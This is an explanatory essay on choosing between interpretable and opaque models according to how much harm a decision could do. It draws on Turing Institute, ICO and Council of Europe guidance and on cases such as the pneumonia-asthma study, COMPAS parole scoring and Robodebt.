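# Choosing between an interpretable and an opaque model according to the harm a decision could do

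## What the choice is and where the rule comes from

Software that helps to decide things about people usually relies on a model, a mathematical procedure that turns facts about a case into a score, a category or a recommendation. A trained person can follow how some models get from the facts to the result, but nobody can follow how others do, and a developer has to choose between the two kinds. How much the choice matters depends on what the software is for. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, describes a random forest (a model that pools the answers of many smaller ones) being used to sort applicants at a licensing agency and to sort patients in an emergency department. A mistake at the agency would probably make someone wait longer for a licence, but a mistake at the hospital may lead to someone dying in the waiting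 room.

Both jobs use the same hard-to-follow mathematics, so the hospital job must be more worrying because of the harm it could do. Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, built a rule on this idea over the next few years. Under this rule, if an opaque model could endanger a person's body, mind, moral standing or rights, the developer should find out whether a more interpretable one is available.

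### What makes a model easy or hard to follow

Developers usually build a model by choosing a model family, a general form such as a decision tree or a neural network, and giving a computer a large set of past cases and their outcomes. The facts about each case, such as age, blood pressure, or months in the current job, are called its features. In training, the computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's answers come close to the real outcomes. The trained model can then produce an answer for a new case.

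Leslie's simplest example has one feature, *x*, and one outcome, *y*:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *ε*

Training finds *a* and *b*, and *ε* is the part of the outcome that *x* does not account for. The model is small enough to keep in mind all at once, and anyone can see how it works. It is linear, so the prediction changes by *b* whenever *x* goes up by one, whatever value *x* starts from. It is also monotonic, meaning that raising *x* always moves *y* in the same direction. If *x* is an exam score and *y* is success in a job application, the model cannot reject one candidate and accept another who is identical except for a lower score.

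An interpretable model is simple enough that a trained person can follow how its inputs produce its output. It can use more than one feature. For example, a model in a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, reproduced in lecture slides from CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), uses only four rules to predict arrest. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defence lawyer could apply the model by hand and readily see that it counts being male against a young client.

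With an opaque model, or black box, no person can follow the route from input to output. Complexity can make a model opaque even when every step of its calculation is available. Leslie points out that even a neural network with a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is formally a "mathematical glass box". It applies fixed operations to its inputs, and anyone who had the parameters could in principle redo the calculation. But the effect of each input depends so heavily on the others that redoing the calculation would not explain why one patient scored higher than another. Publishing the code and parameters therefore does not make such a model interpretable. Not every complex model is opaque, however. A generalised additive model can capture a risk that falls with age and then rises again, and the developer can still draw the effect of each feature as a separate curve.

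The other cause is secrecy. Even a model as simple as the four rules above would be a black box to outsiders if the company selling it kept the rules secret. The usual example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica built a model that reproduced COMPAS results well enough and showed bias against black people. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts Rudin's objection that the journalists could not show that COMPAS reached its results in the same way, only that it might. The two causes call for different remedies, since a contract or a court order can end secrecy but cannot make a model with a hundred million parameters understandable.

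A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates an opaque one so that people can describe it. It is one kind of post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that if a surrogate matched the original completely, including its mechanism, the original would count as interpretable. A surrogate for an opaque model therefore always differs from it somewhere, and developers have to test its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the opaque model does.

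### Interpretability comes in degrees

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote guidance with the Turing Institute that sorts the common techniques into two groups. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* classes eleven techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly "black box". An annex, *Algorithmic techniques*, describes how each works and what makes it harder to follow.

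| Technique | How it reaches a prediction | What makes it harder to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Broadly interpretable** | | |
| Linear regression | Adds up weighted features | More features |
| Logistic regression | Turns a weighted sum into a probability | Features no longer act as a plain sum |
| Regularised regression (LASSO and ridge) | Linear regression with a penalty on the weights | Little; the penalty can thin out the features |
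| Generalised linear model | Adapts linear regression to outcomes such as counts | The extra "link" function blurs each feature's importance |
| Generalised additive model | Adds up one curve per feature | Little; a reader can plot the curves |
| Rule or decision lists and sets | Applies if–then statements | Longer lists, larger sets |
| Decision tree | Follows branching tests to an answer | More branches |
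| Supersparse linear integer model | Gives points that a person can tot up | Little |
| K-nearest neighbour | Finds the most similar past cases | More features, so that similarity is harder to see |
| Naïve Bayes | Combines the evidence of each feature as if it were independent | Little, but it ignores interactions |
| Case-based reasoning | Compares a case with typical examples | Little |
| **Broadly "black box"** | | |
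| Ensemble methods | Combine several models into one | Depends on how they combine them |
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees, sometimes thousands | More trees, bigger trees |
| Support vector machine | Draws a boundary between two classes | More dimensions |
| Artificial neural network | Passes inputs through layers of connected units | Strong curvature, very many inputs |

The ICO cautions that whether the regression models and trees in the first group count as interpretable depends on the number of features. In a linear model with 300 features, every weight can still be read, and a clerk could check any single term of the sum. But an applicant's score is the total of 300 mostly small amounts, some positive and some negative, so an applicant who asks about a refusal may get no honest answer much shorter than the whole list. Related features make the model harder to interpret,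 because each weight describes what happens when one feature changes and the other 299 stay the same, and features such as income and rent seldom change separately. Leslie extends the same example to ten thousand features, where the model is still linear but loses much of its interpretability because people can only keep so many things in mind at once.

A random forest is opaque even though each of its decision trees belongs to a family of models that the ICO calls interpretable. The opacity comes from averaging so many trees, some with thousands of branching points.

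A model's family does not settle whether it is interpretable. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a review from August 2026, still counts logistic regression and rules as interpretable, but only "simple" decision trees. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Leslie remarks that a technical auditor might easily follow an explanation of a support vector machine in 26 dimensions that would mean nothing to a non-specialist. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* defines interpretable models as those that developers and domain experts can directly understand, which leaves out applicants and patients. A developer who calls a model interpretable therefore still needs to specify who can understand it.

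### How the rule took shape

Leslie's 2019 guide allows project teams to use opaque models. Its first guideline is to consider the application, the sector and any system being replaced before deciding how much interpretability is needed. The second is to use standard interpretable techniques where possible. In high-impact or safety-critical settings, Leslie writes, the need for accountability may in some instances make those techniques "an overriding priority", and starting with a black box can waste effort when an interpretable model would have performed very well. Leslie acknowledges that the most effective methods for classifying images, recognising speech or spotting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque. For teams that still want a black box, the third guideline is to weigh the risks, choose explanation tools and plan how to explain results to the people concerned.

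The hedges in the second guideline are worth keeping because the guideline describes a preference that gets stronger as the stakes rise. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Rudin went further in the same year and argued that in many contexts developers should avoid black boxes altogether.

The ICO and the Turing Institute published their joint guidance in May 2020, according to the AI Standards Hub. It keeps the two random forests and much of Leslie's wording, and adds a test based on the kind of data. With social or demographic data, where bias is likely, developers should prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes. With biological or physical data, more complex systems may be appropriate if the aim is scientific insight, such as predicting protein structures, or an operational function, such as steering a vehicle. This makes the preference firmer than in 2019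 for a large class of decisions about people, but ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code.

The most exact wording comes from Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal that the Turing Institute submitted to the Council of Europe in September 2021 and published in 2022. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was then working towards a treaty on AI. Much of the proposal is a questionnaire for project teams, and question 41 is the one about choosing a model. It applies when a team is considering a complex or potentially opaque model, and asks whether the team will take three things into account:

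- what people normally expect to be able to understand, given the system's function and its sector (lenders, for instance, have long had to justify refusing credit);
- the "availability of more interpretable algorithmic models or techniques" in cases where an opaque model poses risks to people's "physical, psychological, or moral integrity" or to their rights and freedoms;
- whether the team has the resources to explain an opaque model if it does choose one, for instance with a surrogate, with sensitivity analysis (nudging an input and watching the output) or by ranking features by their influence.

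The second item is the rule itself. A team that plans to consider all three gets no warning, even if it then picks the opaque model. A team with no such plans gets only a "moderate modifiable risk factor", roughly a middling risk that it could reduce by its own choices. Leslie and colleagues keep the heavier rating, "major", for question 39, which covers systems whose complexity impairs interpretability and which deal with people in ways that could harm their rights. For such a system, comparing models conscientiously removes the moderate warning but not the major one.

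The question also leaves "availability" undefined. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that building an interpretable model as accurate as an opaque one takes considerable subject expertise. If a specialist would need half a year to build the interpretable model, it is unclear whether that model counts as available, and a team under deadline will be tempted to decide that it doesn't.

### What the Council of Europe kept

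The successor to question 41 is in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its first element is context-based risk analysis (COBRA), and the COBRA resources list risk factors for teams to consider. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), a news item of 25 February 2026, announced that the Committee of Ministers had approved these resources, but in the formal decision of that day the ministers' deputies "took note" of them. The resources are not binding, and the Council does not offer them as examples of best practice or as minimum standards.

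In risk factor B.6.2, the Council asks whether a system uses techniques that are "inherently hard to fully explain, predict or verify", and what risks to human rights could follow. It keeps two of the three considerations from question 41. It lists as a risk a mismatch between how intelligible the model is and what the sector requires or expects, and it warns in another passage that the risks may grow where an organisation lacks the capacity to provide surrogates or feature rankings. The Council also added considerations, such as people's ability to challenge a result and safeguards that let a human step in. It dropped the question of whether a more interpretable model is available. The closest equivalent, risk factor B.1.1, has teams compare the AI system with alternatives to building it, which doesn't help them choose between a rule list and a neural network.

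The range of models covered has also changed. In 2021 Leslie and colleagues used separate questions for non-deterministic, probabilistic or evolving models, which are hard to verify (question 38), and complex models, which are hard to interpret (question 39). B.6.2 combines explanation and verification but takes its examples from the question 38 list, and names large language models, the kind behind chatbots, among the probabilistic ones. This updates the text but blurs the line between interpretable and opaque models. Logistic regression produces a probability, so on a literal reading it is a probabilistic model, even though it is among the easiest to interpret. A neural network that always gives the same output for the same scan fits none of the examples well, though the general wording would cover it.

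A developer who followed only B.6.2 could record the dangers of an opaque model, arrange for surrogates and human review, and never train anything simpler. The 2021 wording is more useful for choosing between models, and other publications still share its preference. *Transparent AI* (2025) recommends interpretable models for areas such as medicine and accepts black boxes for lower-risk uses such as targeted advertising, provided they are governed and monitored. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* makes classical interpretable models the primary choice in high-stakes clinical settings where safety and regulation demand transparency, but advises against them when the relationships in the data are highly non-linear.

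A developer applying the rule first rates the harm a decision could do by how serious it is, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The developer then checks the law and, where people could be injured, the requirements of safety engineering, because these binding rules may settle the choice before anyone trains a model. If they don't, the developer builds the best interpretable model they can and compares it with an opaque one on the same task, since nobody knows whether a good interpretable model is available until someone has tried to build one. If the opaque model is clearly better, the developer tests whether post-hoc explanations of it are faithful enough to rely on. The developer decides only after these steps, and may still rule out the opaque model.

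## Rating the harm a decision could do

The 2021 rule covers harm to a person's body, mind, moral standing and rights. One wrong decision can cause all four kinds, but a developer should list them separately. A team that looks only for physical injuries will find none in most software that handles applications and forms.

### Four kinds of harm

Physical harm is injury, illness or death. The Council of Europe gives the example of a system that controls a surgical robot during an emergency procedure, where a wrong decision about the robot's next movement could kill the patient.

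Psychological harm is fear, distress or mental illness. A social media platform's software decides what a child sees next, and the Council of Europe warns that such platforms can contribute to anxiety and depression in children.

Moral harm is damage to a person's dignity, including their standing as someone who can answer for themselves. Suppose a university's software marks an essay as copied, and the university fails the student without asking for her side. This harms her dignity even if she is uninjured and not very upset. Leslie and colleagues use a list of three such wrongs from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. Humiliation leaves a person helpless or takes away control over how others see them. Instrumentalisation treats a person as exchangeable and merely a means to an end. "Rejection of one's gift" makes a person's contribution superfluous. The proposal also has teams ask whether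 a system treats people solely as statistical aggregates. Any predictive model raises this concern, because its predictions about each person rely on the records of others who resemble them. A team can usefully check whether the person gets a chance to show that they are different.

Rights-based harm is the loss of something the law entitles a person to. If a risk score leads a judge to refuse bail, the defendant loses their liberty. The victim may not notice this kind of harm. An older applicant, for example, may never learn that a recruitment filter rejected her because of her age.

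The rule's wording comes from human rights law. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a man had sexually assaulted Y, a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability. Under Dutch law only the victim could make the complaint, and Y was unable to, so the man was not prosecuted. The Court held that the right to respect for private life covers a person's "physical and moral integrity", and that a state may have to protect it against private individuals as well as its own officials. The idea therefore extends to harm by companies.

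"Moral" in that phrase covers roughly everything about a person's integrity that is not bodily. Later texts divide it differently. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to the right to private life uses the heading "Physical, psychological or moral integrity", which is close to the wording of the 2021 rule. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, as given in *Article 3* by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, protects "physical and mental integrity" and deals with dignity in a separate article. The older pair is still in use. A September 2026 post on Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court, quotes it in discussing a home birth in Spain.

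The Council of Europe calls the first of its seventeen areas of concern "Physical and mental integrity and human dignity". The name no longer mentions moral integrity, but dignity includes most of what that term meant. The Council lists a lack of transparency in decision-making among the possible sources of harm in this area. A team that has not yet chosen a model should therefore rate the harm assuming that it may be unable to explain the results.

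### Scale, scope, reversibility and probability

According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page, the Committee of Ministers approved the Council's rating method in February 2025, a year before the lists of risk factors. Under this method, a team rates four things for each possible harm and each affected group.

Scale is how serious the harm would be. The team asks who would suffer most, since the same event can hurt some people much more than others. A week without income is an inconvenience to someone with savings, but someone without savings may go that week without proper meals.

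Scope covers how many people the harm would reach, what proportion of a group they make up (exposure), and how long the harm would last. Leslie and colleagues point out that poorer people may be highly exposed to a model that allocates benefits, because so many of them need benefits to survive. The team should also consider what happens when other organisations use similar systems. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's filter misses out on one job, but could be kept out of work if every large employer used the same filter.

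Reversibility is how far anyone could restore the person to the position they were in before, or an equivalent one. The 2022 proposal has four degrees:

- high, for annoyances such as spending time correcting a record;
- medium, for extra costs, stress or minor ailments that people can overcome with some difficulty;
- low, for economic loss or worsening health with enduring effects;
- very low, for death or long-term illness.

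Harm can become harder to reverse while an organisation delays correcting a decision. Restoring a benefit after a week may put things right, but restoring it after an eviction does not give the tenant their home back.

Probability is how likely the harm is, judged from data if there are any and otherwise from knowledge of the setting. The Council of Europe has teams weigh probability and severity together when deciding which harms to deal with first. In their earlier full impact assessment (2022), Leslie and colleagues put severity first and consider probability second, if at all, following United Nations guidance on business and human rights. For choosing a model, putting severity first seems safer, because a team usually knows much more about how bad a death would be than about how often a model that has not yet been trained would cause one.

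The Council of Europe holds that any method of combining the ratings may take account of both grave harms to a few people and light harms to many. Rights belong to individuals, so a man wrongly held in prison has lost just as much whether he is the only one or one of a thousand. A team that looked only at totals would overlook him. Light harms to many people matter because they add up and can erode trust in an institution, and because a short delay for a million people will be serious for some of them.

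The team also has to consider how much the system influences the decision. The Council of Europe treats the risk as potentially higher where a system makes or reviews a decision, or "substantially informs" it, than where it gives only peripheral support. The system's role mostly affects how likely the harm is. A wrongful refusal of benefits hurts the claimant equally whether an official or a system makes it, but a faulty model is less likely to cause one if an official judges the case independently.

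### The 2022 risk index and what it hides

Leslie and colleagues turn three of these ratings into numbers. They call scale "gravity" and reversibility "remediability", and score each possible harm as follows.

| Gravity | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1: moderate or minor, with no significant or even temporary loss of dignity, autonomy or integrity | 0.5: 1 to 10,000 | 1: unlikely |
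| 2: serious, with a temporary loss | 1: 10,001 to 100,000 | 2: possible |
| 3: critical, with a significant and enduring loss | 1.5: 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 3: likely |
| 4: catastrophic, such as death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty | 2: over 1,000,000 | 4: very likely |

The risk index number (RIN) is the sum:

severity = gravity + people affected

RIN = severity + likelihood

Scores range from 2.5 to 10. A score of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Gravity means the severity of the worst case. The number of people affected is a single estimate for the whole system at full scale. A harm that certainly cannot happen gets a likelihood of zero and is excluded.

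Risk analysts more often multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues add them because they regard the categories as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the real quantity by some factor. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves, since log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*. The bands for the number of people affected fit this description, because their upper limit rises tenfold at each step, up to a million. It is much less clear that "likely" is any fixed multiple of "possible".

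The addition also determines how much gravity counts relative to the number of people harmed. A tenfold increase in people adds half a point and one step of gravity adds a whole point, so one step of gravity counts as much as about a hundredfold increase in people. A critical harm to up to 10,000 people has the same severity, 3.5, as a serious harm to between 100,001 and a million. The proposal's extra weight on gravity is deliberate, and there is a good case for it, but someone who sees only the final score will not know about it.

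The index can give the same score to very different kinds of risk. It adds scores for gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood. For a system that affects up to 10,000 people, a catastrophic but unlikely harm scores 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, and a minor but very likely harm scores 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5. A small chance of killing someone can therefore score the same as a near certainty of causing minor annoyance. The index doesn't score reversibility separately, because the proposal leaves it for a later stage that involves the people affected. Reversibility affects the score only indirectly, through words such as "enduring" and "irreversible" in the definitions of gravity.

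The bands are also easy to misjudge. Leslie and colleagues give a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as an example of high risk, but by their formula it scores 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

The proposal includes some safeguards against these problems. The highest score among all the harms, rather than the average, determines how much care the whole project needs. If a harm rated "unlikely" still scores moderate or high, the team has to confirm with experts and affected people that it is unlikely. Leslie and colleagues also describe the index as preliminary and say that no cost-benefit calculation can capture risks to human rights.

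In its 2026 text, the Council of Europe leaves open how to combine the ratings, and allows calculations, matrices or plain rules. A developer choosing a model would do well to keep the four ratings separate and add a rule, for instance that any decision that could cause a death is high-stakes, however unlikely the death. Some laws and standards have their own scales, such as Canada's impact levels, the EU's high-risk categories and engineering's safety integrity levels, and the developer has to use those as well where they apply.

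### An example: flagging benefit claims for fraud checks

According to the Council of Europe, mistakes in detecting wrongly paid benefits can be severe and often fall on vulnerable people. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 400,000 people and uses a model that scores every claim and flags 20,000 a year. The agency stops each flagged payment until an investigator has checked the claim. The investigators find fraud in 4,000 cases, so 16,000 innocent people lose that income for a time.

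Every harm gets a rating of 1.5 for the number of people affected, because the system has 400,000 people in it. The other ratings below are judgements that a real team would need to test with claimants and welfare advisers.

| Kind of harm | What could happen | Scale | Reversibility | Probability | RIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A sick claimant cannot pay for heating or medicine and dies | Catastrophic (4) | Very low | Unlikely (1) | 6.5, high |
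| Psychological | A suspicion of fraud leads to lasting depression | Critical (3) | Very low | Possible (2) | 6.5, high |
| Moral | The agency treats an innocent person as a suspect and gives no reason they could answer | Serious (2) | Medium | Very likely (4) | 7.5, high |
| Rights-based | A claimant wrongly loses a benefit and then a tenancy, and some groups suffer this more than others | Critical (3) | Low | Likely (3) | 7.5, high |

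All four harms rate high, but for different reasons. The physical harm rates high because of a rare disaster, and the moral harm because something less grave happens to thousands of people every year. They therefore call for different precautions: an emergency payment would mainly reduce the physical harm, and a letter giving the real reason for the check would mainly reduce the moral harm.

Small changes in the assumptions can move a score across a boundary. If the agency paid over a million people, the moral and rights-based harms would reach 8, very high. If the team counted only the 16,000 innocent people whose payments stop, every score would fall by half a point, and the possible death would become a moderate risk even though nothing about it had changed. The psychological rating depends on which version of the harm the team picks. Temporary distress is less grave (2) than depression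 but very likely (4), so it scores 7.5, a point more than depression.

Despite this uncertainty, the tool is high-stakes because it can cause people to lose their income and perhaps their homes, so the 2021 rule applies. The later steps determine which model the agency should use.

Now suppose the tool only sets the order in which claims are checked. The agency's existing rules select the 20,000 claims, investigators check all of them, and payments continue until an investigator finds fraud. At worst, the model causes an innocent person to be checked earlier, perhaps with one group always going first. Even if the team rates that as serious (2) and possible (2), with 20,000 people affected (1), the result is 5, a low risk.

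That result holds only if the queue works as described. If the investigators have time for only 5,000 checks, the order determines who gets investigated at all, so the tool is selecting people again. If the agency holds back payment until the check, the order determines how long people go without money. At 400 checks a day, the last claimant waits 50 working days, or ten weeks. With the most suspicious claims at the front, the people the model rates least likely to be cheating wait longest. The emergency department model in Leslie's guide also only sorts people who are waiting, but a mistake in that order can cause a death.

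### Common mistakes

A team that rates a system's sector instead of its function can underestimate or overestimate the harm. The Council of Europe asks about the two separately, and gives a civil service recruitment tool as an example of a system that could do serious harm outside any safety-critical sector. A hospital is a high-impact setting, but a model that predicts how many bed sheets its laundry will need has little bearing on decisions about patients. At the benefits agency, a program that tells callers the opening hours and the model that stops their payments belong to the same sector but need very different ratings.

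An average over everyone affected can hide the group that suffers most. The agency's model wrongly flags 16,000 of 400,000 people, or 4%. Suppose 40,000 claimants have irregular earnings, and half of the wrongly flagged people are among them. Then the model wrongly flags 20% of that group and only about 2% of everyone else. These claimants may also have less savings, so the harm would be greater in scale as well as more common. The Council of Europe warns that a team can miss such differences if it reports only accuracy or reports too irregularly. The team should rate the worst-affected group separately and use that rating for the whole system.

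Human review doesn't prove that the risk is low either. The Council of Europe describes how people who rely too much on a system's output can create an "illusory" sense of oversight, when the system performs most of the task and their supervision is nominal. A tool that substantially informs a decision is still closely involved in it, even if an official signs the letter. Suppose two officials at the agency share the work of approving every flag before a payment stops. With 20,000 flags and 220 working days a year, each official would review about 45 a day, or one every ten minutes. Before lowering the harm rating because officials review the flags, the team should find out what they can see besides the score, whether they have the authority to reject a flag, and how often they do. Four in five of these flags are for innocent people, so officials who approved nearly all of them would prevent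 very little harm.

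## What interpretability protects against and what it does not

A high harm rating is not enough to justify choosing an interpretable model. Such a model can make the same wrong decision about the same person as an opaque one, and the person is then no better off. The preference makes sense only if following the model's workings lets somebody prevent a harm or put it right. Opacity can get in the way in four places, all of which exist at the benefits agency that flags claims for fraud checks:

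- A learned defect goes unseen. Investigators may have checked one district far more than others in the past, so that the model treats living there as a sign of fraud, and the developers cannot find this in the model.
- A wrong input goes unnoticed. A clerk enters a monthly wage as a weekly one, and nobody can tell from the score that this figure produced it.
- The claimant cannot contest the result, because she does not know which facts to dispute.
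- The official who reviews the flag cannot tell when to override it, having no way to see whether the model missed something about this claim.

The evidence for these protections is good for developers who look for defects, but surprisingly poor for officials who review cases one at a time.

### The pneumonia study

The best-known example of a learned defect comes from a 1990s attempt to work out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Each record held 46 facts, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

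Cooper and colleagues cared most about avoiding predictions of survival for patients who died. When each model picked out about 30% of patients as likely survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. Across the range the researchers examined, the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The models differed much more in size. One needed only ten parameters, while the neural network had about 600, and the researchers noted that it was difficult to see what the network had learned by inspecting it.

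*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why interpretability mattered in a project on pneumonia. One method in the project produced if–then rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors would expect the opposite. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

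The rule therefore accurately predicted what happened to asthmatic patients under the usual care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who could go without that care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records would predict a 5% risk, rank these patients among the safest and recommend sending them home, where 20% would die. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients among them would have had intensive care too.

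The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one set of pneumonia data, the neural network scored 0.86, much higher than logistic regression's 0.77. On the data from the 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02. The project's researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and went forward with interpretable models, such as logistic regression.

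The team saw the deadly mistake about asthma in the rules and reasoned that the neural network had surely learned it too. Nobody had seen it in the network, though people sometimes tell the story that way. The team could have fixed this mistake, for example by leaving out the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get quicker treatment and so look safer than they are. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the team could see the weight and change it.

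Caruana and colleagues write that logistic regression "was used instead", but they do not describe any use on patients. The case is therefore good evidence of how a careful team chose between models, and does not show that the choice saved lives.

Two decades later, they trained generalised additive models (one curve per feature) on the same patients, including a version that also models some pairs of features.

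| Model | AUC on the pneumonia patients |
|---|---|
| **Interpretable** | |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
| **Opaque** | |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (an ensemble) | 0.849 |

The comparison does not include the old neural network, but if it scored 0.02 higher than logistic regression, it would reach about 0.86, roughly level with the best additive model. On this task, the hospitals would have lost almost no predictive performance by requiring an interpretable model.

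The new models learned the asthma pattern again. They also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, probably because those patients got treatment sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list. Nobody had spotted these additional patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning system had produced no rules about them. An interpretable model can therefore reveal one defect in the data without revealing others, so it may be worth training two interpretable models of different kinds and comparing them.

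The curves also exposed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between about 40 and 120 beats a minute, where no patient had a recorded rate. The database stored normal rates as zero, the same value it used for missing ones.

Someone still has to recognise a defect in a readable model. Asthma was an easy case, since every doctor in the project knew that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues can only guess at the causes. The jump at 67 might come from changes in insurance or activity at retirement, while the one at 86 could reflect how doctors treat very old patients or be an accident of the data. Experts can question what a readable model has learned, but this helps much less when they don't know the right answer.

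### A wrong answer in a parole score

Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had a job waiting for him. In July 2016, a New York parole board refused to release him, citing his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, as a significant concern. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler told the story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

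Question 19, one of the inputs to the score, asked a prison evaluator whether the prisoner appeared "to have notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator wrongly ticked yes. Rodríguez could see the error but not how it affected his score, because the company that sells COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret. Without the weights, officials could reasonably suppose that one wrong tick in a long questionnaire made no difference.

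Rodríguez found this out by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after an evaluator reassessed him and changed the answer to that question from yes to no. Few people could make these comparisons. Rodríguez could because he had been in prison long enough to know prisoners with similar histories who trusted him with their reports.

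In Rodríguez's case, an input was wrong and he could not contest the result. A published formula would have helped with both problems, because anyone could have changed the answer, recalculated the score and seen how much it depended on that answer. But the person affected has to be able to see the formula, and a secret points table would not have helped Rodríguez. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, reports that developers of criminal justice tools often refuse to tell defendants how the tools work. A developer who chooses an interpretable model for the sake of the people it scores therefore needs to specify in the contract who may see it.

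Publishing the weights might not have been enough either. Rodríguez could not have learned from them why the evaluator answered yes to question 19, which asks only for an opinion. In September 2016 the coordinator who dealt with his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody corrected the score. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and the board released him anyway. The commissioners could override the score because he was in front of them and could speak about his life.

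### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had no complex model to hide. It looked for people who had received too much benefit by comparing the income they had reported each fortnight with a figure that it worked out from tax records:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. The scheme averages this over 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 as income in each, including those when she had no work. It then treats her as having under-reported her income and requires her to repay benefits unless she can prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

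Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, but it still produced false debts on an enormous scale. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that, partly through private debt collectors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. On the scales used for rating harm, such deaths are catastrophic and irreversible.

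Officials did not need a better view of the model to see the defect. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services had legal advice in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The government went ahead anyway. Question 41 in the 2021 proposal would not have applied, because it concerns complex or potentially opaque models. Catching a scheme like this one requires other checks: whether the rule is lawful, whether its assumptions are true of the people it covers, and who has to prove what.

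Simplicity probably helped somewhat later. Once lawyers knew that a debt was based on averaging, they could use a few payslips to show why it was wrong, without hiring an expert or asking a court for access to a neural network. But most people who got a letter had no lawyer, and many had already paid by then.

### Whether people decide better with a visible model

The fourth claim is that an overseer who can see how a model works knows when to override it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2021) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

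Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some used a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, half saw the model's weights, such as US$350,000 for each bathroom, and half saw only the predicted price. Everyone got the same facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

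In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model and its weights were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed its advice no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, even though participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's prediction.

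The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen so that the models' predicted price would be far too high. People who could see the models' weights moved away from this prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

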